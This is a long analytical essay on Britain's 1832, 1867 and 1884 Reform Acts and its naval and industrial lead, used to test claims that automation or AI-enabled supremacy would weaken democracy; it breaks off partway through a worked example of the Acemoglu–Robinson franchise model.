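# Britain's Widening of the Vote During Its Nineteenth-Century Supremacy, and What It Shows About Dominant Democracies

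## The three Reform Acts and the extent of British supremacy

In 1832, 1867 and 1884 the British Parliament passed three Reform Acts that widened the franchise, the right to vote in parliamentary elections. The share of men who could vote rose from roughly one in eight before 1832 to more than half after 1884. No woman could vote in a parliamentary election from the 1832 Act to the end of the century. Between 1832 and 1884 Britain had the strongest navy in the world and, for much of that time, the most industrialised economy.

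Some people fear that a democracy with an overwhelming lead over other states, such as artificial intelligence might give it, would restrict its own citizens' liberties. Britain looks like a counterexample, because it widened the vote while it led the world. How good a counterexample it is depends mostly on why Parliament reformed. It also depends on how many people got the vote and how large Britain's lead was, and both are less certain than the usual textbook numbers make them seem.

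### The House of Commons before 1832

Parliament consisted of the House of Lords, most of whose members had inherited their seats, and the House of Commons, whose members (MPs) represented constituencies. Spychal (2024), in *Mapping the State*, counts 389 constituencies in the United Kingdom, which elected 658 MPs. England had 244 of these constituencies: 40 counties, 202 boroughs (usually towns) and the universities of Oxford and Cambridge (Aidt and Franck, 2015, *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*). Most English constituencies elected two MPs, whatever their size.

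In the English and Welsh counties, a man could vote if he owned a freehold (property held outright) worth at least 40 shillings (£2) a year. The boroughs had no common rule. *Who could vote?* (Salmon, 2026) describes the main types. In "scot and lot" boroughs, residents who paid local taxes could vote. In "potwalloper" boroughs, any householder with his own hearth to boil a pot on could vote. Elsewhere the vote belonged to freemen, who got their status by birth, marriage, gift or a seven-year apprenticeship, or to the occupiers of particular plots called burgages. Boroughs of the same type could differ greatly in size. Westminster, with 20,000 voters, and Gatton, with two, were both scot and lot boroughs, according to History Home.

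Places like Gatton were rotten or pocket boroughs, constituencies that had very few voters or were controlled by a patron. The patron might be a large landowner, a rich commoner or the government, acting through the Treasury. Patrons in effect chose the MP, and nobody stood against their candidates. In contested elections, men voted openly, so landlords could find out how their tenants had voted and bribers could check that they had got the votes they paid for. Manchester, Birmingham, Leeds and Sheffield had no MPs of their own. Aidt and Franck name only Liverpool as an exception among the big industrial cities outside London. ECPPEC, a Newcastle University project on eighteenth-century elections, records that Parliament abolished only one English constituency between 1695 and 1832, the corrupt borough of Grampound.

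Defenders of the system appealed to "virtual representation", the theory that an MP spoke for the whole nation, so a town without members still had its interests looked after by MPs with property or business there. Robert Inglis, an MP who opposed reform, told the Commons in March 1831 that the system's "absence of symmetry" let in every interest, from land to the colonies to the holders of government debt. *Mapping the State* cites the historian Paul Langford's finding that, for England at least, the theory described the eighteenth-century Commons reasonably well. Inglis feared most that reform would give seats to trade and manufactures at the expense of agriculture, and so of the landed elite, the aristocracy and gentry whose wealth and influence came from owning land.

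### What each Act changed

Each round of reform changed who could vote and also moved seats between places, a change historians call redistribution. The preamble to the 1832 Act, in the British Parliament's *Electoral Reform Bills*, includes both aims. The Act would take seats from "many inconsiderable places" and give them to large, wealthy towns, and it would extend the vote to people who had not had it.

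The 1832 Act extended the borough vote to £10 householders, men who owned or rented a house, shop, warehouse or other building that would let for at least £10 a year. According to Salmon, a man also had to have held the property for a year, lived in or near the borough for six months, paid his local taxes and a shilling for registration, and taken no poor relief in the previous year. Officials could count almost any charity or public aid as relief, so a man might lose his vote by accepting a free vaccination. *How many people could vote in the UK after the 1832 Reform Act?* (Spychal, 2026) equates £10 in 1847 with about £13,000 in 2025. Most of the new voters were therefore middle-class. Rents varied so much that at most 9 per cent of men qualified as £10 householders in Stoke, against 25 per cent in the London borough of Lambeth.

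In the counties, the 40-shilling freeholders kept their votes. Some copyholders and leaseholders with more valuable holdings gained the vote, as did tenants who paid at least £50 a year in rent, even if their landlord could evict them at will. An amendment by the Marquess of Chandos added these tenants, who typically voted as their landlords told them to, as the Modern History Review notes.

The 1832 Act also took votes away. Salmon estimates that for every three new borough voters at least one old voter lost his right, usually because he lived outside the borough or because his borough had ceased to exist. Men who had qualified under the old rules could mostly keep voting for life if they did not move, but many of those qualifications were closed to new voters. The Act was the first to limit the electorate explicitly to "male persons". It abolished 56 small boroughs and gave MPs to Manchester,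 Birmingham, Leeds, Sheffield and other industrial towns. Cannon, in *Reform Acts*, calls this redistribution probably the Act's most dramatic feature.

The 1867 Act dropped the £10 threshold for householders in the boroughs. Any male head of household could now qualify, as could a lodger who paid at least £10 a year. Most of the new voters were urban working men. Miners and farm labourers who lived outside the boroughs gained little, because the counties kept a separate, stricter property test. The accompanying redistribution of seats was modest. Thirty-eight small boroughs lost one of their two MPs, ten new boroughs gained representation, and Birmingham, Liverpool, Leeds and Manchester each gained a seat.

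In 1884 Parliament extended the householder and lodger qualifications to the counties, giving the whole country a single franchise for the first time. The new voters this time were rural labourers, miners and others in the counties. In the drastic redistribution of seats that accompanied the reform, 79 towns of under 15,000 people lost both their MPs, another 36 of under 50,000 lost one, and most of the country moved to single-member constituencies.

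### Counting the voters

| Act | Electorate before | Electorate after | Share of adult men before | Share of adult men after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1832 | 488,500 | 808,000 | 11.8% | 17.4% |
| 1867 | 1,056,000 | 1,994,000 | at most 16.6% (in 1847) | 33% |
| 1884 | about 3 million | about 5 million | about 33% | about 55% |

The numbers of voters come from Cannon. Those for 1832 add his figures for England and Wales (435,000 rising to 653,000), Scotland (4,500 rising to 65,000) and Ireland (49,000 rising to 90,000). Most of the shares come from *Democratizing from Within* (Basu, Boix and colleagues, 2022). The 1847 share is Spychal's, and the share just before the 1884 Act is calculated on the basis that if 5 million voters were 55 per cent of men, 3 million were about 33 per cent. Because the numbers and shares come from different works and may not cover the same area, dividing one by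 the other is unreliable. Cannon does not say what territory his 1867 figures cover. They are probably for England and Wales only, since otherwise the electorate would have grown by a million between 1867 and 1884 with no new Act.

The figures before 1832 are the least certain, because nobody kept a register. Aidt and Franck report two estimates for England. In a 1973 book, Cannon put the electorate at about 344,000, which Aidt and Franck describe as a count of people who voted. Frank O'Gorman assumed that 20 to 30 per cent of voters had stayed at home, and so estimated 410,000 to 450,000. (He seems to have added 20 to 30 per cent to 344,000. If 20 to 30 per cent of the whole electorate had abstained, the total would be more like 430,000 to 490,000.) Aidt and Franck's figures for the electorate after the Act range from 620,000 to 800,000. The 1832 Act therefore raised the English electorate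 by under 40 per cent or more than doubled it, depending on which estimates one uses.

Actual voting rose much more steeply than either. According to counts by the historian D. Beales, which the University of Warwick reproduces, 74,638 men voted in England and Wales in 1831 and 390,700 in 1832. Before reform, so many constituencies had no more plausible candidates than places to fill that most men with a vote had no occasion to use it. Beales's numbers also mean that 344,000 cannot be the turnout at any one election of that period. Cannon presumably combined polls from different years, taking each constituency when it had a contest.

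The registers kept after 1832 overstate the number of voters, partly because some men were listed more than once. A man with property in several constituencies could vote in each of them, and contemporaries thought about one registered voter in ten could do so. Dead voters were also very hard to remove from the Irish and Scottish rolls until Parliament overhauled them in the 1850s and 1860s. Spychal therefore calls his figure of 16.6 per cent for 1847 a maximum and thinks the true share was nearer 15 per cent.

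A similar problem probably explains why estimates for 1884 differ. Basu and colleagues say around 55 per cent of men had the vote after the Act. LSE's *History of General Elections* gives about 40 per cent of men as still without it at the 1885 election, which implies that 60 per cent had it, and some other estimates are higher. If one name in ten was still a duplicate, the 60 per cent would fall to 54 per cent, close to Basu and colleagues' figure, so the five-point difference should carry little weight.

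The share also varied widely around the national averages. In 1847 the maximum share was 20.8 per cent in England and 7.5 per cent in Ireland. It was one man in fifty in County Mayo and, on paper, 58 per cent in the English borough of Beverley, where the generous old franchises survived. After the 1867–68 legislation, the share was 39.2 per cent in Wales and 15.9 per cent in Ireland.

### How far ahead Britain was

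External supremacy is a state's lead over other states in naval, industrial or technological power. These are separate measures, and Britain's naval lead had a different history from its industrial lead.

By 1815, when the wars against Napoleon ended, the Royal Navy was the largest and most powerful in the world, according to O'Brien and Duran (2010), in *Total factor productivity for the Royal Navy from victory at Texal (1653)*. Koyama, Rahman and Sng (2017), in *Sea Power*, a draft paper on naval rivalry, describe its supremacy as uncontested for more than half a century after that. Following the historian Paul Kennedy, they date the start of its decline to 1884, when Britain began a new building programme in response to French ships. Only after that did Britain formally commit to the standard of a navy equal to the next two combined, and by then its rivals were already building many warships.

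Most writers rely on the economic historian Paul Bairoch's estimates for manufacturing. The blogger kwharbaugh's *Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (2005) copies Bairoch's figures for shares of world manufacturing from a book by Paul Kennedy, and Macmillan's *The Industrial Revolution and the Global Divide*, a textbook extract, prints most of the same figures. The extract also gives Bairoch's index of industrialisation per head, which sets Britain in 1900 at 100.

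| Year | Share of world manufacturing: UK | US | Germany | China | Index per head: UK | US | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1830 | 9.5% | 2.4% | 3.5% | 29.8% | 25 | 14 | 9 |
| 1860 | 19.9% | 7.2% | 4.9% | 19.7% | 64 | 21 | 15 |
| 1880 | 22.9% | 14.7% | 8.5% | 12.5% | 87 | 38 | 25 |
| 1900 | 18.5% | 23.6% | 13.2% | 6.2% | 100 | 69 | 52 |

On these figures, two years before the first Reform Act Britain made less than a tenth of the world's manufactures. China made three times as much and India nearly twice as much, mostly by hand. Britain already led in output per head, but it made less than twice as much per head as the United States. By 1860 it made three times as much. Britain's share of world manufacturing output peaked later, around 1880, when the Americans and Germans were already closing the gap per head.

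The blogger doubts that Britain doubled its share of world manufacturing between 1830 and 1860, and suspects that the British figure mistakenly includes Indian output. The index per head rises even faster over those years, but this is only slightly reassuring because it comes from the same article by Bairoch. Figures at Fordham University put Britain's share far higher, at 31.8 per cent in 1870 against 23.3 for the United States. Britain's share is therefore uncertain by about ten percentage points, and the American challenge may have come sooner than Bairoch's numbers imply. Figures for physical output are easier to trust. In 1860–64 Britain mined an average of 86 million tonnes of coal a year, Germany 21 million and France 10 million. According to the Victorian Web, mid-century Britain produced perhaps two thirds of the world's coal and half its iron, though in 1840 it still made somewhat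 less than a third of all manufactures.

Trade and finance supported the navy. Greg Kennedy, a naval historian, counts Britain's merchant fleet, the world's largest, among the foundations of its sea power after the victory at Trafalgar in 1805. The state could also tax and borrow on a scale that no continental rival could match. Between 1688 and 1815, real spending on the army and navy grew fifteenfold while the economy only tripled.

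Britain was not supreme on land. It relied on volunteers, and its army was small by continental standards, with much of it scattered across the empire. Against Napoleon it had sent troops to Spain and Flanders, but it had also paid Austria, Prussia and Russia to field much larger forces. Between 1832 and 1884 it could never have imposed its will on a continental power without allies.

This is a large part of why Patrick O'Brien (2003), in *The Governance of Globalization*, thinks that talk of British hegemony is overstated. He objects to treating nineteenth-century Britain as a forerunner of the United States after 1941, and prefers the word "primacy" for the British case. In 1815, he points out, Britain's economy was still small in world terms and only halfway through its industrial revolution. The powers that met at Vienna that year wanted a balance of power that would, among other things,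 restrain Britain. They did not ask Britain to lead them, and British ministers never claimed that role. Britain also gave way in later disputes with the United States, including those over Texas, Oregon and Venezuela. Joseph Nye similarly argues in Project Syndicate's *American Hegemony or American Primacy?* that Britain, despite its large navy, was never as dominant as the United States has been.

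The comparison with post-war America sets a high bar, and a state can fall well short of it while still building more ships and steam engines than any of its contemporaries. O'Brien's point still matters here because the fear at issue is about overwhelming superiority, which Britain never had over the other great powers combined. Britain was supreme at sea from 1815 to about 1884 and in industry from roughly the 1840s to the 1870s, but never in land warfare. *The decline and fall of Britain*, in Works in Progress, describes the industrial lead as already under threat by 1870.

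The three Acts therefore came at quite different stages of British supremacy. In 1832 Britain had an unrivalled navy, but most of its industrial lead was still to come, so the security of industrial dominance did not move Parliament to reform. The 1867 Act comes closest to fitting the counterexample, since the navy was unchallenged and the industrial lead was near its widest. By 1884 Britain's share of world manufacturing was still close to its highest, but America and Germany were gaining quickly, and the Admiralty was about to start building warships to counter the French.

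## The claim that rulers share power only with people they need

Britain's record can be used as evidence against two fears about democracy, but it is much stronger evidence against one than the other.

One fear, the rivalry claim, is that people would lose their liberty in a state with no serious rivals, because governments freed, schooled and enfranchised their people partly to build the richer economies and stronger armies they needed to avoid defeat. The other fear, the dependence claim, is that rulers share power only while they depend on citizens for work, taxes, armed service, administration or obedience. If AI did the work and the fighting, rulers would no longer have a reason to keep democracy, however many rivals the state had.

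People often merge this claim with the claim that democracy comes from competition between nations. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast about AI, interviewed the computer scientist David Duvenaud in August 2025. Its summary of his view attributes democracy to this competition, in which a country that schooled its people and let them vote gained in output and fighting strength. This account includes both claims, since rival nations put pressure on rulers, who respond by sharing power because their citizens are useful.

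With advanced AI, competition between states could stop favoring democracy and even work against it. In his 80,000 Hours interview, Duvenaud agrees with the host that rulers have no competitive reason to share power with people who do no work, and adds that states which still let such people participate meaningfully will probably be at a disadvantage. If he is right, rivals would endanger democracy, and a state without rivals could more easily remain democratic.

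### What a lack of rivals changes

In *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays on AI and political power, Drago and Laine (2025) argue that rivalry between states limits which forms of society can survive, and that new technology changes which ones do. In ancient times, for example, bronze was scarce, so only a small elite could fight with bronze weapons, and that elite dominated. Iron was plentiful enough to arm whole infantries, and power spread more widely. In the industrial age freedom and competitiveness have mostly gone together, but Drago and Laine see no law of nature that keeps them together.

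A state with an overwhelming lead would escape this pressure. Some people find that hopeful, because such a state could treat its citizens well even if that were inefficient. Drago and Laine disagree, because they expect several AI powers rather than one, and because nobody would have any recourse if a single dominant ruler or a successor were corrupt. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026), a literature review on automation and democracy, similarly suggests that the need to enfranchise workers might fall when there is no war to fight, but it doesn't test this on any particular state.

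Supremacy abroad mainly gives rulers more choice. How they use that choice depends on what they want and on what people at home can make them do.

Britain widened the vote while it held supremacy over other states, at least at sea. The best example is the 1867 Reform Act, passed near the height of its lead. This one case is enough to refute the claim that supremacy must destroy liberty. But it is only weak evidence against the more modest claim that supremacy makes the loss of liberty more likely, and weaker still because Britain was never supreme on land.

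### Garfinkel's argument from industry

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, set out an early version of the dependence claim in his 2021 essay *Is Democracy a Fad?* He begins by noting that states have existed for about five thousand years, that nearly all of them were dictatorships until recently, and that democracy has been on the rise for only about two hundred years. Greek democracy and European witch-hunting each flourished for a couple of centuries and then died out, while other trends, such as the spread of Christianity and Islam, have lasted far longer. One reader objected that Garfinkel gives examples of reversals but doesn't count how often they happen. The objection is fair, because without a count this history justifies some wariness about democracy's future but not much of a forecast.

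His causal argument matters more. It comes from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who hold that elites resist democracy because it subjects them to policies that commoners favour. Elites resist less if they come to fear those policies less or fear revolt more, and Garfinkel thinks industry had both effects. An estate is fairly easy to divide among the people who farm it, but dividing a car factory wrecks it, and its owner can threaten to build the next one abroad. Factory owners also gain from schools that train their workers, so they mind moderate redistribution less than landowners do. Industry gave elites more reason to fear revolt because it gathered workers in cities, where they could form crowds, and the early industrial states armed them in mass armies. Long supply chains also made any disorder expensive.

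Automation would undo most of this. Strikes have no force if machines can do the work more cheaply, and refusing to serve in the army has none if machines do the fighting. Machines might break up protests too. Elites would also have more to lose from voters, since many people would live on welfare payments and have good reason to vote for bigger ones. Garfinkel would bet against democracy, but he warns that theories of this kind are very hard to confirm and that his story cannot explain many historical cases on its own.

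Britain in 1832 is an awkward case for the half of Garfinkel's argument that concerns redistribution. The Parliament that passed the first Reform Act consisted largely of landowners, who on his account had the most to fear from redistribution, and industry had not yet given them the interests of factory owners. They may have feared the new voters less because most of those voters were middle-class and owned property themselves. If that does not explain why they passed the act, the explanation has to come from the other half of his argument, the fear of revolt.

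### The comparison with oil states

Drago and Laine think governments and companies look after ordinary people for two reasons. People bring in taxes or profits, and they affect who stays in power by voting or by threatening the regime. A government that relies on taxing its people's earnings has reason to pay for schools, roads and reliable courts, which make those earnings grow. People who are educated and earning can then bargain for more. If AI did the work, governments would get their money from AI companies and have no financial reason to invest in anyone's education.

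Drago and Laine call this the "intelligence curse", after the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies. Political scientists use the term "rentier state" for a country whose government gets most of its income from such resources. Drago and Laine would take it as a warning sign that the curse had begun if AI companies came to provide a share of government revenue like that of oil in Norway, about 30 per cent, or Saudi Arabia, 75 per cent. In 2022 corporate taxes made up 11.5 per cent of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

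The best evidence they give is a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Between 1995 and 2014 each country had resource income of slightly over $8,000 a head, and each had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and most people still live in abject poverty. (The two measures differ slightly, but not enough to account for the gap.)

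Eibl and Hertog attribute Oman's generous welfare state to the threat of revolt. Although its rulers did not need people's taxes, they needed people not to rebel. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxes on AI use, overlooks this when it lists Oman and Saudi Arabia among countries where most citizens live in abject poverty. Oman's record on child deaths makes that very hard to believe of Oman.

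Drago and Laine have three replies to anyone reassured by Oman. First, the threat of revolt does not remove a regime's incentive to neglect its people. Second, a regime that has bought its people off can go back to repressing them. Third, states with advanced AI could detect nearly every serious threat and defeat an armed uprising with cheap drones. The third reply is the most important, because such technology would remove the threat of revolt that protected Omanis, but it is a prediction that evidence from the oil states cannot confirm.

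Oil states also tell us less about voting than about welfare. Oman's sultan kept children alive without giving their parents control of the government. Where oil does go with autocracy, the reason may not be that rulers have no need of workers. von Knebel, drawing on the political scientist Carles Boix, gives a different one. Owners who can move their wealth abroad have less to fear from voters, because a government that taxes them too heavily will drive them away. Nobody can move an oilfield, so its owners have more to lose from democracy and more reason to support a dictator. Oil states therefore fit the dependence claim, but they fit Boix's theory equally well. (Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, but whether people can keep a vote they already have is a separate question from why rulers grant it.)

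### Taxes, soldiers and the law

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, a paper Duvenaud co-wrote, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) distinguish two ways in which people influence a government. People do so openly, mainly through elections, but they also have influence because governments can't function without their labour and cooperation. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this second kind of influence is more important. They follow the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more inclusive because they relied on citizens for labour, taxes and military service.

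If AI produced most of a country's output, it would also produce most of the tax revenue, and the state would have less reason to foster people's skills. Sharing out the proceeds as a state income would keep people fed, but citizens would lose the leverage they have from funding the government, and the government would gain leverage over them because they would depend on its payments.

Soldiers and police restrain a government in two ways. They may overthrow it, or stand aside while others do, if it does too much harm to the people it recruits them from. They can also refuse particular orders. Autonomous weapons would remove both restraints, and better surveillance might let a state stop unrest before it became dangerous. Duvenaud gives the example of a coup. If someone announces on the radio today that he is the new president, people can ring soldiers they know to check. If a handful of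 administrators controlled a robot army, the plotters would not have to persuade any commanders, and citizens would have no soldiers to ask.

The law also depends on people to write, interpret and enforce it, and on officials to use discretion in applying it. Kulveit and colleagues worry that if AI took over much of this work, the law could become too complicated for people to use in their own defence.

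In Duvenaud's scenario, rulers would lack a reason to extend the vote and also have a reason to weaken it. People without jobs could get richer only by pressing the government for larger payments, so many would become full-time activists. He expects governments to find this pressure destabilising and to look for ways to shut it out.

These arguments are plausible, but little historical evidence supports them. Kulveit and colleagues cite scholars for many of the links but test none of them. They concede that the influence people have from being needed is hard to recognise "because we have never seen its absence". No state has ever managed without its people, so no historical case can show directly what such a state would do.

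Duvenaud's own history is looser. He told 80,000 Hours that Western states have treated people well for 200 or 300 years because "they've needed us", and that freedom, private property and self-determination were the best recipe for growth. For most of that time, British governments protected property and needed workers but denied most of them the vote. A state can treat people well in Duvenaud's sense without sharing power with them, so his account would need more to explain why Parliament widened the vote when it did.

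Duvenaud also uses the English aristocracy as a warning. Aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections, yet most of the new industrial wealth went to other people, and as far as he knows aristocrats even became slightly poorer. He fears that people who own the machines of the future without running them could lose out in the same way. He offers no figures, and his example concerns the aristocrats' wealth, not their hold on Parliament.

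### Two attempts to use more history

In a 2026 forum essay for a programme called Safe AI Germany, Sophia and Arslan look at how democracy arose in France, England and Japan. They also cite research based on V-Dem, a database that rates countries on hundreds of political indicators going back to 1789. From this research they take three conditions that go with lasting democracy: the rule of law, stable political parties and a strong civil society, meaning people's capacity to organise through unions, protests and voluntary groups. Of the three, civil society has the clearest link with countries becoming more democratic.

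They suggest that industry strengthened civil society by bringing workers together in cities and giving employers a reason to want them healthy and literate. People's usefulness would then have led to democracy indirectly, through their ability to organise. If so, automation might weaken democracy slowly, as unions lost members and strikes became less effective, even if no ruler decided that voters had become useless.

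Sophia and Arslan call these ideas extremely rough, and their account of England has mistakes. They describe rotten boroughs as new industrial cities without MPs, but rotten boroughs were small places that did have MPs. They also write that 60 per cent of working-class men had the vote by 1884, but that figure is one estimate for all men, so the working-class share must have been lower. They attribute the reforms to four decades of violent unrest, but whether unrest caused the reforms is one of the main points in dispute.

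von Knebel is more systematic. He collects explanations for the rise of democracy and asks whether automation would weaken each one. He doubts that fear of revolt was the main cause, because countries with heavily armed populations are not noticeably more democratic. This is a poor test for Britain, where a large crowd or a run on the banks could alarm ministers whether or not many people owned guns. He gives more weight to mass armies, since most European countries passed their universal suffrage laws around major wars. But all three Reform Acts came from a state with a small volunteer army. von Knebel himself warns that modern democracy is young, so there are few cases to compare and many other factors that could explain the results.

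### Why Britain is only indirect evidence about dependence

Britain was supreme abroad while it still depended on its citizens at home. Its mines and mills needed workers, its navy and army needed volunteers, and its government needed taxes. The British case therefore can't show whether Parliament would still have widened the vote in 1867 if machines had dug the coal and crewed the ships.

Britain's dependence on its workers was not enough to get them the vote. Parliament needed miners and mill hands in 1831 as well as in 1867. Women also worked in the mills and paid taxes, but no nineteenth-century Act gave them the parliamentary vote. An employer could get a miner's labour by paying him wages, so the miner's usefulness gave him political power only if he and others could threaten to withhold something, such as their work or their obedience, until Parliament gave way.

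None of this refutes the dependence claim, because the claim is that rulers share power *only* with people they need, not with everyone they need. Evidence that rulers gave the vote to people they could easily have done without would refute it. Victorian Britain offers no clear example, because the state needed working people as a class throughout. Nor can Britain simply confirm the claim, because even a Parliament that reformed purely on principle would have been giving votes to people it needed.

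The remaining question is why Parliament widened the vote. If MPs gave way because they feared strikes or an uprising, that supports the dependence claim. If they wanted to beat a rival party, or believed that respectable workmen deserved a vote, their dependence on workers may have had little to do with the reform. It could still have contributed indirectly, for instance by making politicians take working men's demands seriously.

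### A question for each explanation of reform

For each proposed cause of the Reform Acts, one can imagine removing the forms of dependence in turn and ask whether that cause would still have led Parliament to extend the vote:

1. **Work and taxes.** Suppose that machines do the work and the government gets its revenue from them. Employers no longer need healthy or educated workers, and citizens can't bargain over taxes that they don't pay.
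2. **Soldiers and police.** Suppose that machines also do the fighting and the policing. Rulers no longer need to reward people for military service, and nobody in uniform can refuse to fire on a crowd.
3. **The power to disrupt.** Suppose finally that people cannot stop production, make a city ungovernable or overthrow the government. They can still hold meetings and sign petitions, but rulers can ignore them safely.

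These three don't always go together. Oman's rulers had little need for taxes but still feared revolt. A ruler with a robot army might still depend on human engineers. People could also keep some power to disrupt after losing the other two, because autonomous weapons may spread to groups outside government, as von Knebel notes. More often, though, the power to disrupt depends on the others. A general strike frightens rulers because they need the work, and a crowd is more dangerous if the soldiers facing it might change sides.

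A cause that seems to survive all three removals may still have relied on rulers' need for people in some less visible way. Victorian parties, newspapers and ideas about who deserved a vote all developed in a society that ran on human labour, and they might have been quite different in one that didn't. A cause that fails is easier to judge. If Parliament widened the vote in 1832 only because it feared a revolution, a Parliament safe from revolution would have had no reason to do it.

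## The threat of revolution and the Act of 1832

Fear of revolution is the most familiar explanation of the 1832 Act, and the timing makes it plausible. In February 1830 the House of Commons voted down a proposal by Lord John Russell, a leading reformer, to give MPs to Birmingham, Leeds and Manchester. Thirteen months later it voted, by a majority of one, for a much larger reform. Between the two votes, revolutionaries in Paris had overthrown a king and rioters had burned farms across southern England. But Britain had also had a general election and a change of government, so the timing alone is weak evidence that fear of revolution changed the result.

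### From the Swing riots to the Days of May

Landowners led both of the main groups in Parliament, the Whigs and the Tories, and neither had much party discipline. The Tories had governed since 1807 and opposed reform. The Whig leaders had long wanted to give votes to "respectable" property owners and seats to the growing industrial cities. They wanted this partly out of conviction and partly because, as Aidt and Franck note, they expected such people to support the rule of Whig aristocrats. A handful of Radicals wanted votes for all men and a secret ballot.

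The revolution in Paris took place on 27–29 July 1830. On 3 August farm labourers at Sevenoaks in Kent began the Swing riots, named after "Captain Swing", a mythical avenger whose signature appeared on threatening letters to farmers, parsons and landowners. Rioters burned haystacks and farmhouses, smashed threshing machines and extorted money and food. The riots peaked in November and ended the following spring, after troops suppressed them.

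Most of the rioters seem to have wanted work and better wages, not votes. A royal commission in 1834 attributed 300 of 410 cases to low pay and unemployment. Property owners saw the riots as more political. The Lord Lieutenant of Kent, the king's representative in the county, told the Home Office that the rioters "wish Revolution in England". London newspapers worried that farm labourers and factory workers would rise together under radical leaders. In Preston, people paraded the French tricolour down the high street.

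In November 1830 the Tory prime minister, the Duke of Wellington, declared that the country had "full and entire confidence" in its electoral system. Within days he had to resign, and Earl Grey formed a Whig government that intended to reform it. Grey's ministers needed three versions of the bill to get it through. Osborne (2017), in *Comment on a passage in "Why did the West extend the franchise?"*, gives the main votes:

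| Date | Vote | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 22 March 1831 | Commons approve the first bill in principle | 302 to 301 |
| 6 July 1831 | Commons approve the second bill in principle | 367 to 231 |
| 7 October 1831 | Lords reject the second bill | majority of 41 |
| 14 April 1832 | Lords approve the third bill in principle | 184 to 175 |
| 4 June 1832 | Lords pass the third bill | 106 to 22 |

After the one-vote victory of March 1831 the government lost a vote on a detail of the bill, and Grey asked King William IV to dissolve Parliament. The election that followed was in effect a referendum on reform. Whigs and Radicals went from 220 to 289 of the 513 seats in England and Wales, and the second bill passed the Commons easily. Riots broke out when the Lords rejected it, most famously in Bristol. A crowd that the *Morning Chronicle* put at about 300,000 people also marched peacefully to St James's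 Palace in London.

The last crisis came in May 1832, when the Lords defeated the government on an amendment. Grey asked the king to create enough new peers to outvote the Tories. The king refused, and Grey resigned. Wellington tried and failed to form a government during the Days of May, a period of unrest in the Midlands and the North. The king then took Grey back and promised him the peers. He never had to create them, because the Tory lords let the bill pass rather than lose their majority in the House for good.

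The weeks in May 1832 offer the best evidence that the threat of revolution brought about reform, but they are hard to interpret. The peers gave way to a constitutional threat, which the king made possible after a period of disorder, though he had also just discovered that nobody except Grey could govern. There is some evidence that middle-class reform societies such as the Birmingham Political Union supported the disturbances, so ministers had reason to fear the middle class as well as the poor.

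### What Grey meant by revolution

Grey appears to have stated his motive for reform in his first speech as prime minister, on 22 November 1830, when he told the Lords, "The principle of my reform is, to prevent the necessity for revolution." Acemoglu and Robinson quote a version of this sentence in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000) as evidence that the elite reformed to avoid a revolt.

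Osborne thinks Acemoglu and Robinson have misread Grey's remark about revolution. In his view, Grey used "revolution" to mean a wholesale change in the electoral system, including universal suffrage, and hoped that a modest reform would satisfy people enough that they would not demand one. Osborne also shows that Acemoglu and Robinson combined this remark with a statement from a different occasion, in which Grey declares himself as opposed as anyone to annual parliaments, universal suffrage and the ballot. That statement comes from a newspaper of November 1831, and Osborne could not find it in the parliamentary record.

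The speech supports Osborne up to a point. Just before the famous sentence, Grey said that people who would reject a moderate reform "expect revolution and not reform", where "revolution" sounds more like a political programme than an uprising. But he also wanted to avoid "sudden change and violent disturbance", and earlier he connected public confidence in Parliament with the safety of the country. Grey may never have separated the programme from the uprising, since an aristocrat of his generation could easily have assumed that universal suffrage would either come from a revolt or lead to one.

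Only one of the readings supports the threat-of-revolution theory. In Osborne's reading, Grey was responding to public opinion, which a minister can do without expecting a revolution.

### Why a frightened elite would give votes instead of money

If Grey and his colleagues did fear a revolt, they could have tried to prevent it with better poor relief or cheaper bread while keeping power for themselves. Acemoglu and Robinson built a mathematical model to explain why that might fail.

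The model has two players, a rich elite and the poor, who are the majority. Everyone owns some capital, a term that here covers skills and land as well as machinery, and each rich person owns more of it than each poor person. At the start only the elite has political power. Each period then goes as follows:

1. Both sides find out whether the poor are in a position to revolt. The chance that they are is *q*, whatever happened in the previous period. When they aren't, a revolt would destroy everything, so nobody attempts one.
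2. The elite decides whether to extend the vote. If it doesn't, it chooses a tax rate, and everyone gets an equal share of the proceeds.
3. The poor decide whether to revolt. A revolt always succeeds. It destroys part of the country's capital, and the poor divide the rest among themselves permanently, leaving the rich with nothing. If they don't revolt and the elite has extended the vote, the poor majority sets the tax.
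4. People put their capital to work and receive their incomes.

Taxes have an upper limit, because people can move their capital into less productive work at home, which the state can't tax. If the rate is too high, everyone does this and the tax raises nothing.

When revolt threatens, the elite would like to promise the poor generous transfers for ever. But once the danger has passed it has no reason to go on paying, and the poor know this. This is a commitment problem: people don't believe a promise of future concessions because the ruler can break it when the danger is over. Extending the vote solves the problem by handing the decision about taxes to the poor, who will still have it in quiet periods. (The model assumes that nobody can take the vote away again.)

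It also follows that a well-organised working class can be *less* likely to get the vote than a badly organised one. If the poor can threaten revolt often, the elite has to pay them often, and the transfers add up to almost as much as they would get under democracy, so they can accept the money and do without the vote. If they can rarely threaten revolt, they expect a long wait for the next payment, so they would rather revolt while they can, and only the vote will stop them.

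Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that this is why Germany, which had the largest socialist party in Europe, introduced a welfare state while Britain and France extended the franchise. The example is awkward because, by their own account, all German men over 25 could vote after 1870. They count the German Empire as undemocratic because landlords controlled voting in the countryside and parliament could not appoint ministers. These are good reasons, but they mean that Germany lacked free voting and parliamentary control rather than a wide franchise.

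### A worked example

In a hypothetical country with an average of 1 unit of capital per head, 80 per cent of people are poor and own 0.5 units each, and the rich own 3 units each. A unit of capital earns 1 per period in the market and 0.5 at home, so the highest tax that raises any money is 50 per cent. People value next period's income at 90 per cent of this period's, so a steady income is worth ten times what it pays in one period.

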